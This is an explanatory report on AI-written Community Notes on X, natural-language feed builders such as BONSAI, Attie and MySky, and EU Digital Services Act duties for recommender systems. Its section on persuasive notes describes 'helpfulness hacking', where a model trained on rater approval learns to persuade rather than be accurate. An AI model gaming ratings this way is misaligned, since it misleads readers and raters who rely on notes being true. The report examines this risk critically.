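*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written from inside X's Community Notes team, summarises several academic studies of the notes. One found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared on a post. Another found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. A third found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

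The figures on spread apply only to posts that get a visible note, and only after it appears. R Street Institute found that notes that received a verdict waited a median of about six hours for it, which is a long time for a viral rumour. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that 88 percent of all notes were stuck at "Needs More Ratings", without a verdict, a share that had hardly changed in three years.

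Some of those notes have one-sided support, but many have too few ratings. A note effectively needs at least 10 ratings before X will show it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" in June 2026 had fewer.

The system often fails on the disputes where a correction might matter most. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), election-rumour researcher Renée DiResta describes claims, which Elon Musk helped spread, that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI accounts wrote notes, but none of the notes got enough agreement to appear. Requiring agreement across political divides gives each side a near-veto over notes, including those on matters of fact.

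Other platforms have copied X's Community Notes. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, initially using X's open-source technology. Meta's system infers whether contributors have different views partly from how they rate notes. YouTube has tested a similar feature, and TikTok has one called Footnotes. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta's change. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes appeared on politicians' posts, though some did something other than check facts.

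### Models write and people rate

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025), Li, De and colleagues, a group of X team members and academics, proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. They argued that models could cover far more posts, and that people would still trust the notes because trust depends on who evaluates a note rather than who drafts it. They also suggested using the ratings to train the models to write better notes.

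X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can apply to run one. A new writer first submits 50 trial notes, which automated checks test for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, X limits how many notes it can publish according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted

A new writer can write up to 10 notes a day. The limit rises to 50 at a hit rate of 10 percent, and to the maximum of 500 at 20 percent. AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. Raters can see that a model wrote the note.

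AI accounts' share of Community Notes grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of visible notes each day in the early months. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. Indicator was mostly wrong to describe the people behind these accounts as hobbyists and researchers. X's engineers disclosed in autumn 2026 that they ran the largest AI writer themselves. DiResta reports that its six accounts wrote 55 percent of all notes shown in September and over 90 percent of the notes from AI accounts.

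X calls this system the Community Writer. One model predicts which flagged posts are likely to get a visible note. Two versions of Grok, one specially trained on what raters have found helpful, then research the posts and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the system drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were shown.

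Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as any other AI writer. DiResta accepts that people still decide what appears, but argues that X has taken back much of the power it had said it was giving to users. X can also run its own models and search its own posts at a scale that an outside volunteer would have to pay for. About 9 percent of X's AI notes are shown, which is about the same rate as for other leading AI writers and lower than for some prolific human ones, so X dominates more because it writes so many notes than because its notes are better.

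So far the AI notes seem mostly to add to what people write. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86 percent since AI began writing them. On 42 percent of posts with a visible note, no person had proposed one. R Street Institute found that the number of notes written by people held steady at 54,000 to 70,000 a month between September 2025 and March 2026.

X has since begun to mix the two roles. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post, a model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. Contributors' votes still determine whether the note appears.

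### How good are the AI notes?

Studies by R Street Institute and by Li and Bakker appear to disagree on whether X shows a larger share of AI notes than of human ones. In R Street Institute's data, X showed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, and X showed 13.1 percent of its notes, compared with 18.0 percent of human notes on the same posts.

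The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. R Street Institute compared AI notes with all human notes, including many on posts that few people saw. AI writers work only on posts that users have already flagged, and those posts are more likely to attract raters. Comparing notes on the same posts removes that advantage but gives people a different one, because they can write a note as soon as they see a post. On posts with both kinds of note, people had usually written first.

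The table compares Li and Bakker's 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human ones. Raters can attach tags to explain their votes. The percentage for good sources covers favourable and mixed ratings, and the last two rows cover mixed and unfavourable ones.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown by X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Labelled unhelpful by X | 1.1% | 4.1% |
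| Tagged as citing good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Tagged as not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Tagged as incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

To allow for the difference in timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes then had a small but real advantage, averaging a helpfulness of 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

Li and Bakker write that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters. On the scale from 0 to 1, their model puts it at 0.012 for that group, compared with 0.098 among neutral raters and 0.095 among left-leaning ones. Li and Bakker had told the AI writer to look for sources from across the spectrum so that both sides would accept its notes. It may still have relied on sources that the right trusts less, such as Reuters, the BBC and CNN,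 all of which it cited more often than people did.

The AI writer's clearest weakness was correcting posts that didn't need it. It sometimes took jokes, satire and opinions literally. Raters recognized that a note on a joke was bad even if it was accurate, which the model had missed.

### Persuasive notes that are wrong

A model trained to earn good ratings may learn to be persuasive rather than accurate. Li, De and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that it could get worse as models become better at assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim. The bridging formula does not directly protect against this, because a falsehood that appeals to both sides gets a high helpfulness score.

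Li and Bakker's results give some reason for concern. Raters preferred the AI notes' sources and neutral tone, but tagged the notes as incorrect about as often as human ones, so the higher ratings came with no detectable gain in perceived accuracy. Raters can also miss errors, especially in a polished note with several links. Li and Bakker found that the AI notes cited somewhat more reputable websites, but a reputable source can still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

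X's system increases the pressure to please raters at almost every stage. It trains one of its Grok writers on notes that people found helpful, picks the draft that it predicts raters will receive best, and rejects others that a model predicts will fail. One filter does check evidence, by comparing screenshots of a post's images or video with screenshots of the sources. If a note says a photograph is old, the source must contain the same photograph.

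The 97 percent accuracy figure can't show how accurate notes are now, because it comes from notes on vaccines written before AI writers existed. A better test would have experts check a random sample of visible notes without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Li, De and colleagues also propose helping raters directly, for example by having one model argue against a note and another argue for it before people vote.

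### Trying the method on ordinary posts

X has also tried to find ordinary posts that people with opposing views like. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (June 2025) describes a pilot with a small group of American contributors. X used its existing data to pick some of them for their range of viewpoints and chose the rest at random. When a post's early likes suggested broad appeal, X asked them to rate it and give a reason, such as that it was funny or brought people together on a divisive subject.

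X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it said the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help it "spotlight posts that are liked by people who normally disagree". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, covered an update to the pilot on 24 July 2025. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published results or later news of the pilot.

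Scale would be a serious obstacle. If X asked for only 10 ratings on each of 100 million daily posts, it would need a billion ratings a day. The entire ratings file that R Street Institute analysed contained 35.5 million. X could limit voting to popular posts or use likes instead. But note raters all answer the same question and can answer no, whereas people like posts for many reasons, and a missing like may mean disapproval, indifference or that the person scrolled past.

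### Real votes or a model's guess

A language model can make up for the shortage of voters by predicting what each side would approve of, and it can do this for every post before the post has spread. The Diverse Approval ranking used GPT-4o mini to simulate an average Republican and an average Democrat. Li, De and colleagues propose something similar for training note writers. A model would predict how various kinds of users would rate a draft, and the system would calculate the draft's helpfulness from those predicted ratings, but real people would still vote on the finished note.

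It is still unclear whether such predictions are accurate enough to replace votes. Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that directly tests how well language models predict which notes or posts opposing political groups will approve of. The closest evidence comes from the Community Writer, which has several filters, including a version of Grok trained to predict whether X will show a note. After all the filtering, X showed between 7.9 and 10.5 percent of the notes submitted from the main lists of flagged posts.

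That low rate may not mean raters disliked the other 90 percent, since many of those notes never got enough ratings. The filters do seem to save people's time, since the Community Writer produced 52 percent of the notes shown while using only 22 percent of all ratings. But they predict a note's overall success, not what the left and the right will each think of it. X also has no votes on the roughly 200,000 drafts that were never submitted, so nobody knows how many good notes the filters threw away. X could find out by sending raters a random sample of the rejected drafts.

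The Community Writer lets real votes override its own filters. It checks for new ratings every minute and, after as few as three, can delete a note that the filters approved. Its predictions of a note's outcome improve as more ratings come in. If X dropped the voting, it would lose this way of finding a model's mistakes, along with the data it needs to retrain the model when opinions change.

In the earlier example, the votes show that the right rejected note A. A language model would have to infer this from the note's wording, and might rely on stereotypes about what Republicans dislike. It would also have to decide what an average Republican is, though Republicans disagree with each other about trade, war and vaccines. The voting system is crude too, because it reduces politics to a single axis, but it places people on that axis by their votes on notes.

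Outsiders would also lose a way to check decisions. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that anyone can reproduce the algorithm's decisions from X's public code and data. With simulated approval, an auditor who reran a published prompt would learn only whether the model gave the same answer again. Manipulation would become easier because a campaign pushing a bad note would no longer need many accounts with voting histories that place them on different sides. It would need only the right wording, which it could find in private by testing drafts on a similar model.

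Predictions are still useful where votes are scarce, such as for choosing which posts to show raters. That gives the model considerable influence over what people vote on. A quota based on hit rates also encourages every AI writer to avoid subjects on which agreement is unlikely. Raters can still reject the notes, but if a model cast the votes as well, X could no longer truthfully tell readers that people with different views had found a note helpful.

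## Feeds that users describe in their own words

A platform can also let each user decide what their own feed should prioritize. Language models make this much easier, because people can type a sentence where older tools required keywords and rules. In a small field study, feeds built this way mostly matched their descriptions, but some participants found building them too much work. Instagram and Threads offer simpler controls, though Meta hasn't said in its announcements how strongly these affect ranking. In the best available test, ranking by what people say they want reduced anger, but mostly by showing people less from the other political side.

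### From a sentence to a ranking

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2025) describes a system that builds Bluesky feeds in four stages. A user in Cleveland might ask it for "more local news, less outrage".

In the planning stage, GPT-4o turns the sentence into a draft list of sources and preferences. It searches a database of 1,277 existing feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs" (ready-made sets of accounts) and writes search queries. For Cleveland, it might propose an Ohio news feed, a search for "Cleveland city council", and preferences to include local news and limit outrage. The user can edit all of this, and can mark types of posts as "preferred" or "strongly preferred", or choose to see them less often or never.

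Next the system gathers up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours, and then checks for new ones every 30 minutes.

GPT-4o then reads each post, including any images, and scores its relevance from 0 to 10. A score of 8 to 10 means the user strongly prefers such posts, 5 to 7 means they prefer them, 3 to 4 means they expressed no view, and 1 to 2 means they want fewer. The system removes posts that score 0.

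Finally, it ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, where

popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

The system combines the three orders with a weighted Borda count. Each post earns points for its place in each order, and the system multiplies those points by weights that depend on which of four presets the user picks. Only the order counts, so the most popular post earns the same popularity points whether it has a million likes or a hundred.

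Here are three invented posts. First place in an order earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| Post | Relevance | Popularity | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report that the council will close a library | 9 | 38 | Second |
| Resident's furious post about the closure | 2 or 8 | 200 | Newest |
| Photo of a street festival | 6 | 59 | Oldest |

The furious post is both local news and outrage. The scoring bands have no place for a post that the user wants both more and less of, so its score depends on which preference GPT-4o puts first. With a weight of 0.5 on relevance and 0.25 on each of the others, the totals are

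newspaper report: 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25

furious post, treated as outrage: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.00

furious post, treated as local news: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.50

The furious post therefore ranks first if the model labels it news and second if the model labels it outrage. Even when labeled outrage, it ranks above the festival photo, which scores 0.75, because it is newer and has more replies. A user who asked for less outrage may be surprised that the popularity formula counts a reply as two likes.

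The user can correct this by choosing a preset that favours relevance. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the furious post would score 0.4 and drop below the photo, which would score 0.9. The user could also ask never to see outrage, which would remove this post and every other resident's angry posts about the library.

"Local" is harder to get right, because BONSAI has no data on where accounts or posts come from. It can search for the word "Cleveland", but it could easily miss a resident who writes only "they're closing our library". One person in the study asked for posts from people nearby. The system couldn't do this but suggested other content, and the person eventually settled for a feed about zines and print media. El Malki and colleagues conclude that future versions should tell users more clearly what the system cannot do.

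### Fifteen people and 36 feeds

In July and August 2025, fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried BONSAI for a median of 11 days and gave interviews at the start and end. They built 36 feeds, more than half of which combined several topics. Fifteen of the feeds included a request to remove or reduce something, such as "outrage-farming content" or any mention of the United States.

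Seven annotators checked whether 14 randomly picked feeds followed their descriptions, each comparing 60 posts with the relevant feed's instructions. They rated 70 percent of the posts relevant, including 26 percent perfectly relevant. They rated another 16 percent irrelevant and said 7 percent should have been excluded.

That is a decent result for a prototype, but it shows only that the feeds matched the text, which may not have described what the user wanted very well. It is also hard to say how much BONSAI improved on Bluesky's default feed without running the same check there.

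Four participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it was worth it. One of them spent an extra five minutes adding accounts by hand and said this "sharpened the feed dramatically". Five were content with their first feed and saw little point in refining it. The other six were disappointed with theirs and either stopped using it or started a new one. People who had used older feed builders tended to be more patient. One estimated that a feed that took five minutes to build in BONSAI would have taken hours with rule-based tools.

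Some participants felt freer because BONSAI does not learn from what they click. One enjoyed liking and replying to posts without worrying about what the feed would show next. Others could follow a colleague out of politeness and still keep that colleague's posts out of their feed. This is an advantage over ranking by engagement, given the evidence from X that people often reply to posts that conflict with their values.

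But several participants struggled to put their wishes into words. One couldn't describe their sense of humour. Another wanted fewer posts that promoted products without quite being advertisements, but couldn't define them. A third wanted to see less about a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people couldn't escape the conflict. Some wanted to show the system examples of posts instead, or have it learn partly from their behaviour.

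Eleven days is too short to show whether people would keep their descriptions up to date. The sample is too small and too heavily academic to show how common any of these reactions would be. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* quotes El Malki acknowledging that not everyone is ready to make the effort.

Cost is another obstacle. A feed with ten sources could require GPT-4o to read and score 1,000 posts before the user sees anything, and the system cannot reuse those scores for someone with different preferences. El Malki and colleagues think a large platform would need to leave most of the ranking to cheaper models and use language models mainly to set and refine users' goals.

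### Attie and MySky

Bluesky now has its own feed builder, Attie. Jay Graber, who stepped down as chief executive to work on it, announced it in March 2026 on her blog, The Liquid Frontier. Users describe the posts they want, and a coding agent builds the feed. According to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026), the app runs on Anthropic's Claude and was open only to invited users at first. One sample prompt in Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* is for electronic music and experimental sound.

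Graber's post does not explain how Attie chooses sources or scores posts, and the method affects both cost and control. If the agent writes ordinary code that runs without the language model, the model makes its choices once, when it builds the feed, and an expert could read the code. If a model also has to judge every new post, as in BONSAI, the feed costs more to run and is harder to predict.

Attie, Bluesky's AI assistant for custom feeds, began as a separate app. People could create and view feeds there, and were to be able to use them inside Bluesky later, according to heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*. Particle.news' *Bluesky Launches Attie, an AI App for Custom Feeds, Facing User Backlash* reports that many Bluesky users dislike AI and that about 125,000 had blocked Attie's account within days. In *On Attie, atproto, and AI*, the developer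 dame.is takes the view that neither the worst fears nor the best hopes for Attie had come true after seven months.

*Bluesky推AI開發工具Attie 簡化網站遊戲創作* (葉, 2026) reports that in October Bluesky extended Attie beyond feeds to websites, games and quizzes, and that users can connect their own AI model or choose one with open weights. If Attie also offers this choice for feeds, it could affect them a good deal, because two models may classify different posts as "outrage". It is unclear how many people use Attie to build feeds.

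MySky, a Bluesky feed that grew partly out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, starts everyone with a working feed that they can adjust. AT Protocol's *MySky*, written by Jonathan Stray, describes a settings panel that shows every stage of the ranking. By default, predicted engagement and constructiveness count equally, and users can turn either one down. Another panel shows where each post came from and what raised or lowered its ranking, which is close to what BONSAI's participants had asked for.

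MySky has about 60,000 daily users, a small minority of Bluesky's 47 million accounts even allowing for inactive ones. As of September, those users couldn't yet describe a feed in words, but Stray wrote that a language model that scores posts against a user's prompt was "coming soon".

### Controls on Instagram and Threads

Meta offers controls to far more people, but those controls do less. Instagram introduced a page called "Your Algorithm", or "Your Algo", in December 2025, starting with Reels. The page shows an AI-generated summary of the topics Instagram thinks a user likes, and the user can type in topics to see more or less of. Users can also name topics they never want to see, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Enables More User Control Over Reels Feed*.

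Threads users had been jokingly addressing posts to the algorithm, and in February 2026 Meta turned these posts into working requests with a feature called "Dear Algo", according to Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature*. A user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post and says what they want to see more or less of. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

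The table draws on Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated) and Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026).

| | Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Dear Algo (Threads) |
|---|---|---|
| How the user asks | Edits a list of topics | Writes or reposts a public post |
| What changes | Recommendations in Feed, Reels and Explore | The Threads feed |
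| How long it lasts | No stated limit | Three days |
| Where it is available | Worldwide, in English | At launch, the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand |

Neither announcement includes the number of people who use the control. The retention figure Meta gave in July for a similar Facebook tool doesn't show how many people ever try it. Social Media Today predicted that most people would ignore Instagram's control, as they have ignored many privacy and security settings, but it gave no data.

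Both announcements describe requests about topics, which would cover only half of what the user in Cleveland wants. Cleveland news is a topic, but outrage is a tone that can occur in posts about anything.

The three-day limit suits someone who wants to avoid spoilers for a television series, but it is a nuisance for anyone with a lasting preference. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the limit may change. Hayes also says that engaging with lots of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing similar ones. A request to see more of something can therefore have an effect after the three days, but a request to see less can't last in the same way, because people can't engage with posts they don't see.

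Requests on Threads are also public, so people who want fewer posts about dieting, gambling or miscarriage have to reveal that to others. They may be the people who most need this control.

Meta has not disclosed how it weighs a Dear Algo request against other signals or what happens when requests conflict, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Instagram labels some recommendations with phrases such as "From Running", and Threads labels posts that it shows because of a user's request. These labels are useful, but the same post might have appeared without the request.

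A fair test would use pairs of automated accounts with identical histories, where only one account in each pair asks to see more of a topic. Researchers could then compare how much of the topic each account saw before, during and after the three days, and repeat the test with requests to see less. Meta's announcements report no such measurement.

People's impressions of older controls differ. In the BONSAI interviews, one person said that asking Twitter for less of something had no effect, and another said the same of Bluesky. A third still saw politics on Bluesky after muting 30 keywords, but found that Twitter's "not interested" button worked. These are anecdotes about other companies' tools, but they show why a button that appears to work needs testing. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to a control that few people use, or that barely changes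 anything, while its ranker runs as before.

### What people say they want and what they click

People prefer feeds ranked by engagement, as measured by time spent. El Malki and colleagues cite a long-running test at Twitter in which people kept on a chronological feed viewed about 38 percent fewer posts a day. In Meta's experiments in 2020, a partly chronological feed cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Economists call choices like these revealed preferences and distinguish them from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

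*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compares Twitter's engagement-based ranking with users' stated preferences for the same posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed each user these tweets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like them.

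Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and rated its political tweets lower. The extra time people spend on algorithmic feeds is therefore a poor measure of how much more they value what they see there.

The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

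Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and it shifted readers' own emotions in the same direction. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about as common, so people who ask for less outrage may mostly want less of it directed at their own side.

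The new timeline also did no detectably better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about the other side, so giving users what they want may not reduce polarization as a by-product.

A small change to the method gave a much better result. With only three possible scores, ties are common. If a user says yes to 14 of the 20 tweets, the ranking has to drop four that the user wanted. When the researchers broke ties by dropping hostile tweets first, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. A platform could likewise choose the less hostile of two posts that a user wants equally. It would still be making a value judgement, but the user would lose very little.

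These findings may not generalise widely. Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of the tweets for engagement, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed. Milli and colleagues also discuss an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found the opposite pattern for race and religion, with engagement ranking showing people more from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may endorse political loyalty on reflection but act on some other group preferences more automatically.

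The study also asked people to judge tweets they had just read, which is easier than describing a whole feed in advance. The study is therefore better evidence for asking users "do you want more like this?" than for asking them to write a prompt.

### Who gains control

Graber argues that the major platforms use AI to keep people on their apps longer and to shape what they believe, through systems that users can't inspect and didn't choose. Mike Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, makes a similar case in Techdirt, where he describes a feed he built that follows only what he expressly wants. Both have an interest in Bluesky's success, but the argument doesn't depend on that. European Union regulators have also called for feeds to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. If millions of people set their own rules, no single company decides for everyone what a good post is, and each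 person can read and change the rule that ranks their feed.

This argument is much stronger on Bluesky than on Instagram. BONSAI could work only because Bluesky lets outside developers read its posts and supply feeds. A user who dislikes how one feed builder interprets a request can try another. On Instagram, Meta designs the control, interprets the request and decides how much weight to give it relative to predicted engagement.

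The BONSAI study also gives some support to the worry that people will shut out opposing views. One participant asked for trustworthy, neutral sources and added that a little liberal bias was fine but conservative outlets were not. Another felt bad about writing such rules but admitted that their ordinary feed was an echo chamber too. Others used BONSAI to find newspapers and people they would never have come across otherwise. Rankers trained on engagement also narrow what people see, but users at least know about the exclusions they write and can remove them.

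Most people will probably never describe a feed, so the default ranking will continue to matter more than any of these tools. For those who do, the model still makes many of the decisions. Five of the 15 participants in the BONSAI study barely edited their first feed, which left GPT-4o's choice of sources and preferences largely in place. Descriptions can also be ambiguous: "local news" could mean council meetings or crime reports, and "outrage" could include a peaceful protest. Chat models have their own leanings when they choose news outlets and posts, and a user who sees only the finished feed is unlikely to notice them.

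A feed builder could reduce this problem by showing users the posts that are hardest for it to classify. BONSAI already shows users its list of preferences, but a preference such as "limit outrage" looks reasonable until it removes something the user wanted. Examples would also help people who can recognise what they dislike but can't define it. One question about the resident's furious post would probably help the user in Cleveland more than a longer description would.

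## What European Union law requires of ranking systems

In the European Union, a platform can break the law by offering a feed control that barely works. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain how they rank posts, and requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their rankers create. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties on the largest platforms. By early December 2026, it had fined X for breaching other parts of the act but had not reached a finding on X's ranker. Its most direct challenge to a ranker, a case against TikTok, was still at a preliminary stage. The duties apply to both trained networks and written prompts, but nobody has settled how much of either a platform must disclose or which changes require a new risk assessment.

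### The duties

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. These must include the most important criteria for determining what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also explain any options users have for changing these parameters. *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that platforms don't have to list every parameter. Its examples of parameters include watch history, time spent and location.

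Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have further duties once the Commission designates them as "very large".

| Article | What a very large platform must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before deploying functions likely to have a "critical impact" on them | The article does not define "critical impact" |
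| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as testing and adapting the ranker | The platform must consider the effects on fundamental rights |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditors all relevant data | The public version can leave out confidential information |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | It need not be the default |
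| 40 | Explain the ranker's design, logic and testing to regulators on request, and give researchers data | Platforms can raise objections about security and trade secrets |

The systemic risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public debate, minors and mental well-being. They also include harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, so a platform has to assess both whether its ranker spreads harmful posts and whether it suppresses lawful speech.

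Platforms must give researchers access to public data, such as posts anyone can view, without undue delay. For other data, researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. If the platform objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator then decides within 15 days. Both kinds of access are only for research on risks in the EU, so a study like the seven-week experiment on American X users probably wouldn't qualify.

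### The case against X

The Commission opened its case against X on 18 December 2023. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* breaks this down into €45 million for the paid blue tick, which the Commission considered deceptive, €40 million for failing to give researchers data, and €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements.

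None of these breaches concerned how X ranks posts, but the second affects what outsiders can learn about ranking. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that X's terms forbid people to collect even public information independently, for example by scraping. The 2024 audits of X's feed relied on automated accounts for this kind of collection.

X had 90 working days to fix its data access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's plan for doing so in mid-July 2026. X then had six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), so its deadline is about mid-January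 2027.

On 26 January 2026, six days after X published its new code, the Commission extended its 2023 investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender and said it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). It also opened a separate investigation into Grok's functions on X, after users had asked the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The extended investigation has to deal with two systems, a ranker adapted from Grok that does not read posts and a separate Grok model that labels them.

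Both investigations appeared to be still open in early December 2026, and searches turned up no preliminary or final findings on X's recommender. Since the case began nearly three years ago, X has replaced the ranker it used then and repeatedly changed the new one's weights.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three yearly risk reports assessed Grok. The Digital Services Act covers a platform's service and its "related systems", and Vergnolle concludes that Grok is one or the other. Her argument is about the chatbot, but it is even stronger for ranking, because Article 34 explicitly names recommender systems. One of the reports also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own ratings. Vergnolle adds that the US administration is pressing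 the EU to enforce the act less strictly.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a notice dated 6 November 2026, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

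Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators studied about 20,000 videos with advice from specialists in mental health and in the design of ranking systems. They concluded that TikTok's system for spreading out similar videos does not work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), this is because the ranker prioritizes viewing time over users' choices to see less of something.

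The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort how its platform works.

The finding is preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

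The criticism of TikTok's risk assessment looks well founded. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok's 2025 report lowers its rating for a broad group of risks, including repeated exposure, from medium-high to medium after mitigation. TikTok bases the lower rating partly on its removal of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its system for spreading out similar videos handles videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether that system works.

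TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which showed that TikTok had made changes to reduce repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of users. That group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Withholding a safety measure from vulnerable users is hard to defend. But if TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing them with everyone else would show whether the changes worked, and regulators should ask for that comparison.

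The remedies would probably help people who press "not interested" and keep seeing the same videos, but they would do less for someone with an eating disorder who asks for more videos about weight loss. When researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger fell, but mostly because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side. Regular testing would therefore need to cover the new ranking as well as the old one.

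If the Commission's objection to viewing time became final, X and LinkedIn would also find parts of their ranking harder to defend. X announced better predictions of reading time in October, and LinkedIn's ranker predicts whether a member will linger on a post. In July the Commission reached a preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook that named their personalised recommendations among several addictive features, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported. Final decisions could take a long time. Isola noted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that an earlier case had dragged on for a year or more after such findings.

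### What is a "main parameter"?

In Article 27, "parameters" means the criteria that most affect a user's feed. Engineers use the same word for the numbers a model learns in training. Meta's HSTU has up to 1.5 trillion of these, and listing them would not help a user understand the feed.

For a ranker trained on engagement, the obvious candidates for main parameters are the actions it predicts and the weight of each. The weights X published in August would be a good start on explaining "relative importance". But the predictions also depend on inputs such as the author's record and the paid blue tick. If adding the tick substantially raised a post's predicted replies, the tick would arguably be a main parameter, even though no engineer had written a rule to reward it. X could test its own model for this effect.

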